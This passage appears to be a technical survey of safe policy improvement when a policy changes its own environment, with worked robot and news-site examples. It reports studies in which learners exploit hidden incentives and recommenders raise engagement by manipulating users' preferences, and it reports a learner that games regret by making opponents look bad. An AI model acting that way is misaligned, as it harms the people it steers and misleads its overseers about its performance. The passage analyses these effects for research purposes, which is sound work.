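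For safe policy improvement, though, the global gap can be misleading. Suppose the operator has deployed the random policy in a ten-stage chain. This policy is performatively optimal but unstable. The tie leads to environment A, where the data would correctly show that "always 1" survives every time, compared with 35% for the current policy. The switch would pass a safety test that treats the environment as fixed, but deploying "always 1" would bring about environment B and cut survival to 11%.

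### How small the global gap can be

Mandal recovers an approximate form of global stability by assuming a bounded transition range. For every state and action, the transition probabilities must stay within a total distance $\varepsilon_P$ of one fixed reference rule. The map can still jump within that range, and the rewards can respond in any way. Hedge without the visit weights then gives a global gap of at most

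$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2T}}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the second term is 900$\varepsilon_P$. No policy's return can exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon_P$ exceeds about 0.011.

Mandal calls such a floor unavoidable when the learner sees only trajectories from its deployed policies. The proof uses a single choice among K actions, all but one of which succeed half the time. The remaining action, which is hidden from the learner, succeeds slightly more than half the time if the policy chooses it less than half the time, and slightly less than half the time otherwise. If K is at least 20, any algorithm that sees at most K/(24$\varepsilon_P^2$) trajectories has an expected gap of at least γ$\varepsilon_P$/(8(1 − γ)) for some choice of the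 hidden action.

With 20 actions and $\varepsilon_P$ = 0.1, the result covers only the first 83 trajectories. A learner with enough data to identify the hidden action could bring the gap close to zero by mixing policies that choose it exactly half the time with policies that choose it just under half the time. The gap in the survival chain remains however much the learner knows, but in short chains it shrinks with the square of ε rather than in proportion to ε.

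### Responding to a policy or to its actions

Performative reinforcement learning and Chandak and colleagues' episode-to-episode formulation both describe environments that change because of the agent, but they differ in what determines the next environment.

| | Immediate response | Gradual response | Episode-to-episode response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment depends on | The deployed policy | The deployed policy and the previous environment | The previous environment and what happened in it |
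| If the operator restores an old policy | Its old environment returns at once | Its old environment returns over time | The change may be permanent |
| If two systems start alike and run the same random policy | They have the same environment | They have the same environment | Their environments may differ by chance |
| Typical case | A rival who studies a published pricing rule | Users who slowly learn how a platform behaves | A machine that wears out with use |

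For example, a robot might have a fixed policy of running each day with 5% probability. The wear on its motors depends on the days it actually runs, so two robots with this policy can have different amounts of wear. A rival who reads the policy responds to the 5% probability, perhaps before the robot has ever run.

In the episode-to-episode formulation, switching policies adds no error to a forecast for the very next episode. This exception does not hold if the environment responds to deployment itself, because even the first episode under the candidate policy then takes place in a new environment.

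The formulations become similar when an agent interacts with many people and the effects fade. On a platform with a million users, the share who see each kind of item will be close to its probability under the policy, so a response to actions looks much like a response to the policy. The gradual model of Rank and colleagues would then be a reasonable description. Neither that model nor the immediate one includes external drift, so seasonal changes in demand would have to be modeled separately.

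Modelling permanent effects requires the episode-to-episode formulation. If the robot runs with any fixed positive probability, its motors eventually wear out and its returns from both running and walking approach zero. Judging policies by their long-run environments would rate all such policies the same, although some would earn much more in the first 100 days. If the robot only walks, the long-run environment depends on how worn the motors were at the start, and Rank and colleagues' assumptions exclude this dependence. The same problem arises with a patient whose infection has become resistant to an antibiotic.

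### Policies deployed on the way

All of these algorithms learn by deploying policies, and none of the main theorems limits how much worse than the safe policy any of those policies can perform. Mandal et al. and Rank et al. bound the distance to a stable point, which may perform worse than the policy it replaces. In the one-state example, an operator who starts at the optimum, θ = ¼, and retrains without a regularizer moves directly to the worse stable policy.

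Chen and Huang's algorithm must try out policies to estimate each gradient. Their simulation ran for 401 iterations with 1,000 directions each and two evaluations per direction, for a total of 802,000 evaluations. They computed these from a known model, but in a live system each evaluation would mean deploying a different policy for long enough to measure its performance. Their continuity results imply that a trial policy close enough to the current one performs almost as well, but they do not derive a guarantee that every policy in the sequence performs at least as well as the initial one.

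Mandal's 2026 paper comes closest to bounding interim harm. Because the final mixture consists of all the policies deployed during learning, its global gap is their average shortfall from the best fixed alternative. The safe policy is one such alternative, so the bound limits the operator's average loss relative to running the safe policy in the same environments. For two actions and γ = 0.9, the first term of the bound takes about 3,500 rounds to fall to 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return.

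But an average can be acceptable even when a few deployments are very bad. The comparison also evaluates the safe policy in environments that other policies created, where it may do much worse than it would have if the operator had left it in place.

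## What "no worse than the safe policy" can mean

Safe policy improvement guarantees that a new policy will do no worse than the old one. When policies change their environment, this guarantee is incomplete until the operator chooses the environment in which to judge the old policy. The operator could use the environment the new policy has produced or the one that would exist if the old policy had stayed in place, and these choices can lead to opposite decisions.

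### Two readings of one guarantee

Let $\pi_c$ be the candidate and $\pi_s$ the safe policy. As before, J(π, k+δ | π′) is the performance of π in episode k + δ if π′ runs until then. The same-environment reading of the guarantee requires

$$J(\pi_c,k+\delta\mid\pi_c)\;\ge\;J(\pi_s,k+\delta\mid\pi_c),$$

and the own-environment reading requires

$$J(\pi_c,k+\delta\mid\pi_c)\;\ge\;J(\pi_s,k+\delta\mid\pi_s).$$

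The two readings differ only in their right-hand sides. In the same-environment reading, the safe policy is redeployed for one episode after the candidate has been changing the environment, whereas in the own-environment reading, the safe policy has been deployed throughout.

Under passive drift, the policy that runs in the meantime does not affect how the environment changes, so both right-hand sides equal J($\pi_s$, k+δ) and both readings become the condition in SPIN's guarantee. Chandak and colleagues limited SPIN to this case, so they did not have to choose between the readings. They also describe safety informally as the requirement that an update not reduce the performance of an existing system, such as a doctor's original prescription. That seems closer to the own-environment reading, since a patient would want to do at least as well as if the original treatment had continued.

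### A robot with regular maintenance

The earlier robot's wear was permanent. For a simpler illustration, suppose regular maintenance keeps the wear at a steady level that depends on how often the robot runs. If it runs a share p of the time, wear cuts all its returns by a fraction 0.5p, so its average daily return is (8 + 2p)(1 − 0.5p). The table gives the returns at p = 0 and p = 1.

| | On a robot that always walks | On a robot that always runs |
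|---|---|---|
| Return from walking | 8 | 4 |
| Return from running | 10 | 5 |

Suppose walking is the safe policy and running is the candidate. On the worn robot, running earns 5 a day and walking would earn 4, so the candidate passes under the same-environment reading. But always walking would have earned 8, so the candidate fails under the own-environment reading. An operator who relied on the same-environment reading would earn 3 a day less than by always walking.

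The same-environment reading also rejects a switch from running back to walking. If running is the existing policy and walking is the candidate, walking scores 8 and running scores 10 on an unworn robot, so walking fails. Walking passes when each policy is scored in its own environment, because running then scores only 5.

The problem remains when updates are small. If the operator raises p from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, every step passes under the same-environment reading. The first step lowers the average return from 8 to 7.79, but it passes because always walking would earn only 7.60 on the slightly worn robot. After ten steps, the average return is 5. A candidate that destroyed the robot would also pass, because both policies would then earn nothing.

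The same-environment reading does answer the narrower question of what the robot should do tomorrow if it has already been running for months. For that one day, running is better than walking, 5 to 4. A lasting return to walking would still be worth more, because maintenance would eventually restore the motors.

If the environment never settles, the own-environment reading must also specify the day or period it covers. For the earlier robot, whose wear is permanent, a guarantee for day 10 would allow running, but a guarantee for day 60 or for the total return over 100 days would not.

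### Stability, optimality and regret

A policy is performatively stable if it passes the same-environment comparison against every possible safe policy, and performatively optimal if it passes the own-environment comparison against all of them. With regular maintenance, always running is the only stable policy, because running beats walking at any level of wear. Always walking is optimal, because the average return, 8 − 2p − p², falls as p rises.

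Safe policy improvement is less demanding than either, since the candidate only has to do at least as well as the safe policy. But a proof that an algorithm reaches a stable policy can support only the same-environment reading. Chen and Huang wrote in 2025 that all earlier extensions of performative reinforcement learning looked for stable policies.

The two kinds of regret divide in the same way. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round t after the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. For a learner that took those actions, the ordinary regret and the policy regret relative to always choosing y are

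$$\sum_t\big[r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y)-r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_t\big[r_t(y,\dots,y)-r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big].$$

In the ordinary version, y replaces the learner for one round at a time, keeping the history that the learner created. Arora and colleagues, who write these sums in terms of losses, point out that nobody could play this way, because the opponent would have to react to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly played others.

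They also describe how a learner can cheat by repeating an action that makes the opponent respond with the worst possible result whatever the learner does next. Its ordinary regret then stops growing, as in the case of the destroyed robot, but it has only learned "how to make its competitors look bad".

Policy regret is not always the stricter measure. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether keeping it low also keeps ordinary regret low, and the robot is a case where it does not. Always walking has no policy regret relative to running, but its ordinary regret grows by 2 a day, because a single day of running on unworn motors would earn 10.

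### The missing half of the comparison

The own-environment reading is usually the one that matters to an operator deciding whether to switch, but it is hard to test. Before the switch, the operator has data on the safe policy in its own environment but none on the candidate in the environment it will produce. After the switch, the operator has data on the candidate but can no longer observe what would have happened under the safe policy.

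The same-environment reading is easier to check once the candidate is running. The candidate's data show how well it performs, and importance sampling can estimate how the safe policy would perform in the same episodes, provided the candidate sometimes takes the actions the safe policy would take. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) similarly note that current data can confirm that a model is stable but generally cannot show that it is optimal. They liken stable points to echo chambers because the data contain no evidence against the model in use.

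According to *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), finding an optimal model without any assumptions about how people respond requires an exhaustive search of the possible models. Safe policy improvement compares only two policies, so it needs no such search, but even one trial of the candidate would mean deploying it before the guarantee is in place. The trial would also compare the two policies over different periods. If the robot earned 8 a day before the switch and 5 after it, some of the drop might be due to rust that would have formed anyway.

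Trying a policy may also have effects that can't be undone. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent, using an opponent whose responses after the first round depend only on the learner's first action. If that action is wrong, the learner loses every later round whatever it does, yet its ordinary regret is zero.

Trials become informative if the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory, so the later part of the block reflects the action's own effects. With a finite set of actions, policy regret then grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ over T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

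An operator with many separate robots could leave some of them walking and compare the two groups. This measures both policies at the same time, but it requires that the groups not affect each other, which is doubtful for users of one social network.

In a simulator, the operator can run both policies from the same starting point. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Better Gets Worse* for agents that repeatedly update themselves, and they define an improvement by the own-environment comparison. They tested 90 update decisions, divided equally between two simplified forms of poker and a set of multi-agent games. In 51 of them, none of the options that looked best in a quick evaluation was among the best after deployment. In a further poker experiment, 2.5% of apparent improvements made the agent worse when opponents had one step to respond, and 51.7% did when opponents had eight.

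Wang and colleagues also propose using a limited number of accurate simulations where they are most likely to change the decision. On a simulated highway with eight candidate updates, the average shortfall from the best choice was 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when they divided the simulations evenly. But the gain was small in one poker game, and the result in the multi-agent games was inconclusive. The method chooses the option with the highest expected improvement, so it does not limit the probability of choosing a worse policy. It also depends on a simulator that reproduces the environment's response.

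### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's performance into two parts, which they call learning and steering. Applied to a change of policy, and with J(π | π′) for the long-run performance of π in the environment that π′ produces, the division is

$$J(\pi_c|\pi_c)-J(\pi_s|\pi_s)=\underbrace{J(\pi_c|\pi_s)-J(\pi_s|\pi_s)}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_c|\pi_c)-J(\pi_c|\pi_s)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

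Learning is the gain in the existing environment, and steering is the effect of changing that environment. When the robot switches from walking to running, learning is 10 − 8 = 2 and steering is 5 − 10 = −5, which add up to the loss of 3.

When the environment consists of people, steering can be positive for reasons those people would object to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, notes that firms with high "performative power" (a large influence on people's behaviour) can steer populations towards outcomes more profitable for the firm.

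Suppose a news site's safe policy recommends calm stories and its candidate policy recommends outrageous ones. Readers click on 40% of the calm stories and would at first click on 30% of the outrageous ones. After months of the candidate policy, they would click on 60% of the outrageous stories and only 20% of the calm ones. The candidate passes under both readings. It wins 60% to 20% if both policies are tested on the changed readers, and 60% to 40% if each is tested on the readers it produces. Only a test that ignored the candidate's effect on readers would reject it, because it would compare the initial 30% with 40%.

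This is a serious objection to counting a policy's effects on its environment, because a test that includes them can reward the news site's policy for changing its readers instead of serving them. But in the robot example, a harmful switch passes a test that leaves them out.

### When learners find the incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how a learning algorithm comes to exploit such effects. They call it auto-induced distributional shift when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. They do not consider it bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. They are concerned about a recommender that improves its accuracy by making users easier to predict.

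An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Krueger and colleagues used a simple game to test whether the incentive stays hidden. Cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should therefore always defect.

Ordinary training nearly always produced this result. When an added outer loop periodically replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best, the learners often cooperated. Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any outer loop: in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, although its settings gave future rewards no weight.

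The same outer loop had similar effects in a simulated news recommender, where seeing a topic raised users' interest in it and users who disliked their recommendations tended to leave. Accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, learners trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate learners trained without it.

Repeated safe policy improvement can act as an outer loop of this kind. Even if each candidate policy learns only from immediate clicks, an operator who keeps the policies that perform best after deployment will favour those that change users in ways that improve performance.

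As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from its own influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. They also warn that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from creating an incentive to preserve them. An incentive to preserve preferences could discourage changes that people make for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

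Cooperating in the game is like having the robot walk, because both give up some reward now for better conditions later. We want the robot to make this trade, but Krueger and colleagues did not want their learner to. The two cases are mathematically alike, so the operator has to decide which parts of the environment a policy may change for its own benefit.

### Whose preferences count

One reply to the objection is that J measures the wrong thing, and that counting influence would be harmless if J measured people's interests. The choice of measure does matter. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) considers forecasts of whether people will cooperate. Different forecasts can be self-fulfilling, and maximising accuracy doesn't determine which of them a learner chooses. People's welfare depends on what they do, and accuracy doesn't measure it.

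But a policy that changes what people want also changes how they rate the result. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues measured this effect with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained one recommender for immediate engagement and another for long-term engagement. They then used three standards to score the items that users chose, including the preferences those users would have developed with a random recommender. They also trained a third recommender with all three scores in its objective.

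| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

If J is engagement, replacing the first recommender with the second passes the own-environment comparison, since the second scores 7.49 and the first 5.71. The replacement fails if it is judged by the users' initial preferences. A recommender trained on all three scores had somewhat lower engagement but did far better on the other two.

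The operator would need these scores before deployment, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on past interactions to predict how users would change under a new recommender. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the one trained only for long-term engagement, putting its total over the three standards at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. A safety test needs a reliable bound, so a correct ranking is not enough. The method also assumes a known rule for how users choose among items, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

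In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined eight ways to choose which preferences count and found a flaw in each. In one example, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, influencing him gives a higher total than leaving him alone from the third step on. If only his final rating counts, a single step is enough. Judging everything by his initial preferences protects him if he starts out opposed, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the policy that scores best keeps him one.

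Making a system short-sighted does not solve the problem either. Clickbait can raise engagement today while eroding users' trust, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it. A longer horizon would account for the lost trust, but it would also give the system more time to increase its reward by changing people.

The most cautious of the eight proposals resembles a safety test. It accepts a policy only if every set of preferences that the user could come to hold rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that no other improves on by every set of preferences. With the safe policy in place of doing nothing, the test becomes

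$$J_\theta(\pi_c)\;\ge\;J_\theta(\pi_s)\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

where $J_\theta(\pi)$ scores everything that happens under π by the fixed preferences θ. This is the own-environment reading, repeated for each set of preferences. It would still allow a tutor or a therapy chatbot to influence people in ways that all their possible selves would approve of.

This test can be too cautious. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, and Carroll and colleagues expect the same in many other settings. They also acknowledge that "doing nothing" can be hard to define for a real system. Safe policy improvement avoids that difficulty because the safe policy already exists, but that policy also influences people. If the news site already recommends outrage, recommending calm stories fails the test because readers who have come to prefer outrage would click on them less.

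## Telling self-caused drift from external drift in the data

To judge a candidate policy in the environment it will produce, an operator needs to know how much of the past drift the deployed policy caused. The usual evidence is a log of past actions and returns. Some logs contain no information about the cause of the drift, however long they are. In others, each action's effect is so small compared with the daily noise that a robot would wear out before it had collected enough data to measure the effect.

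### Two environments with the same log

Suppose rust multiplies all the robot's returns by 1 − c each day, and each day of running multiplies all later returns by 1 − b. A robot that has run every day earns, on day i,

$$10\,\big[(1-b)(1-c)\big]^{\,i-1}.$$

The log therefore determines only the product (1 − b)(1 − c). If returns have fallen by 1% a day, pure rust (c = 0.01, b = 0), pure wear (b = 0.01, c = 0) and many mixtures of the two fit equally well. Random noise doesn't help if it has the same distribution in both environments, because each possible log then has the same probability in both. A statistical test that correctly identifies wear 95% of the time will therefore also mistake rust for wear 95% of the time.

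After 100 days, the operator considers walking for the next 100. Suppose the manufacturer's tests have shown that walking earns 80% as much as running on the same motors.

| | Pure rust | Pure wear |
|---|---|---|
| Daily return in the log | 10.00, falling to 3.70 | 10.00, falling to 3.70 |
| Total for the next 100 days, running | 232 | 232 |
| Total for the next 100 days, walking | 186 | 293 |

The robot should keep running if the cause is rust and walk if the cause is wear. If the operator is sure that neither time nor running improves the motors, they can conclude that walking would earn between 186 and 293. Running would earn 232, which is inside that range, so the operator still can't tell which is better. If better lubricants have been offsetting some of the wear, the upper limit of 293 could be wrong.

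### What varied actions add

If the robot ran on some days and walked on others, we can separate the effect of wear (b) from that of rust (c). Rust lowers the next day's return whatever the robot did, while wear lowers it only after a run. We can therefore estimate b by comparing the change in returns after a run with the change after a walk, once we adjust for the higher return from running on the day itself.

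It matters why the robot walks on some days and runs on others. If it runs only when there are many orders, heavy loads may be damaging the motors rather than the running itself. If the operator switched from walking to running in June, a steeper decline from then on could be due to summer heat. Choosing the gait at random each day, with known probabilities, avoids both problems because the choice is then unrelated to the load or the weather.

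As in ordinary importance sampling, the log must also include every action that the candidate policy might take, and Chandak and colleagues assume that it does. In a stationary problem, only the immediate consequences of an untried action are unknown, but here its effect on later episodes is unknown too. Suppose the candidate sometimes jumps, and the log contains only walking and running. The log would be the same whether jumping is harmless or the first jump breaks the motors, and importance ratios can't correct for drift that no logged action caused.

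Trying each action separately may not be enough either. If the motors overheat when the robot runs for several days in a row, isolated runs will understate the damage from running every day. When the robot runs on a random 20% of days, the chance that it runs every day in a given week is 1 in 78,125. An operator with a log from this schedule has to assume that the damage from separate runs adds up.

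### Identifying the effect of a prediction

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when a log can reveal the effect of a prediction on its outcome. One example is a lender whose default forecasts determine its interest rates. For a person with features x and a prediction ŷ, they want to know

$$M(x,\hat y)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)\big],$$

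which is the average outcome Y if the lender sets the prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted. With M, the lender could work out the effects of a new model before deploying it.

Without further assumptions, a log from a deterministic model provably does not identify M, which describes how outcomes depend on the features and the prediction. Suppose the model predicts ŷ = x and the average outcome is 1.5x. The features may contribute x and the prediction 0.5ŷ, or the prediction may contribute the whole 1.5ŷ. Both explanations fit the log equally well.

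Randomizing the predictions makes it possible to tell self-caused drift from external drift, provided that the old model could also have made every prediction the new model would make for a given person. But a lender would have to set interest rates partly at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle to this.

They also find two ways to identify M from a deterministic model, both of which assume that the effects of the features and the prediction add up. One works when the prediction rule is more complex than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the outcome is αx + βŷ and the model predicts ŷ = x² + x. If the data show an average outcome of 2.5x + 0.5x², the x² term must come from the prediction, so β = 0.5 and α = 2. This fails if the features might also have a curved effect. The other way uses predictions that take only a few values, such as "approve"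 and "reject". Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical but receive different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures the prediction's effect.

Similar reasoning could work for a robot on a fixed schedule. If it ran and walked in alternate weeks, wear would lower its returns in steps. Rust that built up smoothly could not produce those steps, but rust that varied from week to week could.

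Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their conditions on US Census income data. They kept people's real features but simulated outcomes in which the prediction had an effect of strength α. They then fitted a model to data generated under one predictor and tested it under a very different predictor trained on shuffled labels.

When the original predictor was deterministic and linear, giving the fitted model access to the predictions made it worse, because the model attributed the whole outcome to them. The paper's equations imply that this adds d² to the mean squared error, where d² is the average squared difference between the two predictors. A model that ignores the predictions adds only α²d², which is a quarter as much at α = 0.5. Access to the predictions removed the extra error when the experiments added noise to the original predictions, rounded them or made the predictor more complex.

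With 200,000 records, even a little noise in the predictions was enough. With 5,000, the error grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend updating models gradually. They built their simulations to satisfy the conditions, so the results don't show how often real data would. Their framework also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome, whereas the robot's problem consists entirely of effects that carry over.

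### Identifiable but not detectable

Identifiability is about what we could learn from unlimited data. Suppose each run lowers all later returns by 0.1, and daily returns have random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The robot runs on a random 20% of days, and we have already subtracted the immediate advantage of running from the returns.

The difference between two consecutive days contains the noise of both, so its variance is 2² + 2² = 8. After n days, the comparison between changes that follow a run and changes that follow a walk has a standard error of

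$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{0.2n}+\frac{8}{0.8n}}=\sqrt{\frac{50}{n}}.$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, we need a standard error of about 0.1/2.8. This takes about 39,000 days, or 107 years, and includes 7,800 runs, but 80 runs are enough to reduce walking's return from 8 to zero.

Much of the difficulty comes from looking only one day ahead, because the damage from a run is permanent and also shows up in later days' returns. We could instead fit each day's return to the total number of runs so far, plus a straight-line trend over time for external drift. By a rough calculation, this would take about 650 days and 130 runs, which is still more than the motors can survive.

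### Running in blocks

Long blocks of the same action make the effect much easier to see. Suppose the robot walks for 50 days and then runs for 50. We fit a straight line to the returns in each block and compare the slopes. Each slope has a standard error of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{12}{50\,(50^2-1)}}\approx 0.0196,$$

so their difference has a standard error of about 0.0277. The effect of 0.1 is 3.6 times as large, which gives about a 95% chance of detection after only 100 days. Blocks work better because 50 runs in a row add up to a loss of 5, while the noise on any one day stays at 2.

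But the experiment causes the damage it measures. After the running block, the robot earns 3 a day from walking instead of 8 for the rest of its life. Weaker effects don't make the test much safer, because they require longer blocks. If each run lowered returns by only an eighth as much, the blocks would need to last 200 days for the same precision, and the total damage would still be half as large.

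With only two blocks, the operator also cannot separate wear from external drift that speeds up halfway through. Using many blocks in random order could help, but it would require more running. Comparing running and walking robots within a fleet, as suggested earlier, would avoid this problem. With 50 robots in each group and independent noise, 12 days would give about an 85% chance of detection. Each robot in the running group would lose 1.2 a day from then on.

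Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues built a detector on the same principle in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). A classifier temporarily replaces its normal rule with a fixed pattern of labels that reverses after each block of cases. The detector then tests whether a label made similar cases more or less common by the end of the block. In simulations, longer blocks made detection more likely. Conventional drift detectors could detect changes in the data but could not identify their cause.

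But the detector is not reliable enough for a safety test. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of simulations with no self-caused drift, although the threshold was 1%. Gower-Winter and colleagues also describe how external drift could mislead it by moving cases from one part of the pattern to another within a block. Using the detector also requires an operator to misclassify some real cases on purpose, which may be unethical.

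### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment repeatedly turns a treatment on and off for a whole system. Researchers used the design in the 1930s and 1940s to compare diets for dairy cows, and online marketplaces now use it to test prices and matching rules. A ride-hailing company can switch an entire city between two pricing rules so that drivers under one rule don't affect drivers under the other. However, earlier treatments can affect later results, a problem called carryover.

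Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that carryover lasts for at most m periods. They use a result only if the treatment has been the same in that period and the m before it. Switches must therefore be far enough apart to leave usable results but frequent enough to give many independent comparisons. For a worst-case set of outcomes, they prove that the best design is to flip a fair coin for the treatment every m periods, except that the first and last blocks last 2m periods. With 12 periods and m = 2, the coin flips come at periods 1, 5, 7 and 9.

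Setting m, the assumed number of carryover periods, too low biases the estimate. In one simulation, carryover lasted two periods and the full effect was 3, but a design that assumed one period gave an average estimate of 2. Assuming three periods removed the bias but made the variance about 50% higher than assuming the correct two.

For the robot, no finite m is correct. Suppose the operator uses this design for 100 days with m = 10, and each run lowers later returns by 0.1. Wear from much earlier blocks is the same on average whether the robot is now running or walking, so it cancels out of the comparison. On average, the estimate would favour running by about 0.4 a day, but a robot that always ran would earn 3.45 a day less over the 100 days than one that always walked.

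Bojinov and colleagues propose testing whether m is long enough by comparing experiments designed for two different values of m. The test needs either two separate units or two periods so far apart that carryover from one can't reach the other. A single robot with permanent wear has no such periods.

In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) assume that carryover fades at least exponentially, but it need not end by a fixed time. External conditions may change in any way. They estimate the difference between always using the treatment and never using it under the same external conditions, which is the own-environment comparison. With a standard switchback over $T$ periods, the error shrinks no faster than $T^{-1/3}$. Discarding the results just after each switch improves this rate to $T^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Hu and Wager state that their assumption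 excludes effects that accumulate or persist.

Newer work mostly still assumes some limit on carryover. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) provides a test with a guaranteed error rate for any number of observations, but only if the analyst correctly specifies how long carryover lasts. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) covers several units at once and leaves carryover of unlimited duration to future research.

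*Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019) is closer to the robot's problem because its designs estimate habituation, the effect of repeated exposure, separately from the effect of a single exposure. They do this by varying the treatment both over time and across units such as households. An operator with only one robot, or one national health system, has no other units to compare.

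## Forecasting a new policy when its own actions cause the drift

A log with varied actions can show how much of the drift the deployed policy caused, but an operator still has to turn that evidence into a forecast. This is the purpose of OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains), the estimator in the 2022 paper by Chandak and colleagues. It forecasts the candidate's total performance over the next L episodes if the candidate π runs in all of them:

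$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{k=n+1}^{n+L} J_k \;\middle|\; H_1,\dots,H_n\right].$$

Here $J_k$ denotes the candidate's performance in the environment of episode $k$, and $H_1,\dots,H_n$ are the logged interactions. SPIN extends the trend that the logging policy produced, whereas OPEN is meant to predict the trend that the candidate will produce. An operator could forecast the safe policy's performance the same way to get both sides of the own-environment comparison.

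### The assumption about performance

OPEN assumes that the candidate's current performance is enough to predict how that performance will change when a given policy runs. If the candidate's performance in environment m is j, then for every policy π′ that might run in episode i,

$$\Pr(J_{i+1}=j' \mid M_i=m;\ \pi')=\Pr(J_{i+1}=j' \mid J_i=j;\ \pi').$$

On the left we know everything about the current environment, and on the right we know only one number. That number is enough for the robot whose runs each cut all later returns by 1%, and we don't need to know how many times it has run before. Say running would earn 9.51 today. Running tomorrow will then earn 9.41 if the robot runs today and 9.51 if it walks.

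The rule for these changes must also stay the same over time. Stationary environments and passive drift are both special cases.

A single past performance value is sometimes not enough to predict the next one. If performance follows a seasonal wave, for example, it could be rising or falling when it passes through a middling value. Chandak and colleagues therefore let the prediction use several past values, and the last two are enough for a simple sine wave. Performance may also jump between levels, as long as the jumps follow a pattern visible in past performance.

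Chandak and colleagues prefer to make a single assumption about performance itself, since that is what the operator wants to forecast. They argue that an assumption about the hidden cause of the drift, such as friction in a motor or a user's interests, would require a second assumption about how performance depends on that cause. For example, friction could rise smoothly while performance jumped. It can also be impossible to work out the hidden cause from past interactions.

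### Correcting the score and the drift

Like SPIN, OPEN begins with an importance-sampling estimate, $\hat J_i$, of the candidate's performance in each past episode. This estimate is unbiased if the importance ratio for every action the candidate might take stays below some constant.

The trend in these estimates is still the wrong one, because the logging policy $\beta_i$ was running when the environment changed from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$. OPEN therefore multiplies the next episode's estimate by $\rho_i$, the importance ratio for the whole of episode i. A change in the environment counts for more if the candidate would have been likely to cause it. Theorem 1 of the paper states that this gives the right answer on average:

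$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[J_{i+1}\mid J_i=j]=\mathbb{E}_{\beta_i,\beta_{i+1}}\big[\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}\mid M_i=m\big].$$

The proof follows what happens when the candidate runs for one episode in environment m:

1. The candidate's expected performance in the next episode is a sum over every interaction h that it could have and every environment m′ that could follow:
$$\sum_h \Pr(h\mid m;\pi)\sum_{m'}\mathcal T(m,h,m')\,J(m'),$$
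where J(m′) is the candidate's performance in m′.
2. The log contains interactions produced by $\beta_i$. The probability of h is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities. The environment's part is the same for both policies, so Pr(h | m; π) equals ρ(h) times Pr(h | m; $\beta_i$).
3. The transition function $\mathcal T$ needs no correction. The next environment depends on m and h, and it makes no difference which policy produced h.
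4. Ordinary importance sampling in episode i + 1 supplies J(m′), because $\hat J_{i+1}$ is right on average in every environment.
5. Putting these together gives the right side of the theorem. The assumption about performance then lets us replace "the environment is m" with "the performance is j".

Step 3 shows where OPEN stops working. Reweighting past interactions can't correct for a rival who responds to a company's published pricing rule, because the next environment then depends on the policy itself. It also has trouble with damage that occurs only after running several days in a row, because the next environment then depends on several past interactions. Chandak and colleagues note that each case would need its own correction.

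The theorem needs the ratio for only one episode of drift, not a product over the whole history, because current performance summarises the effect of everything before episode i. Each pair of neighbouring episodes then gives separate evidence about how the candidate changes its environment.

### A worked example

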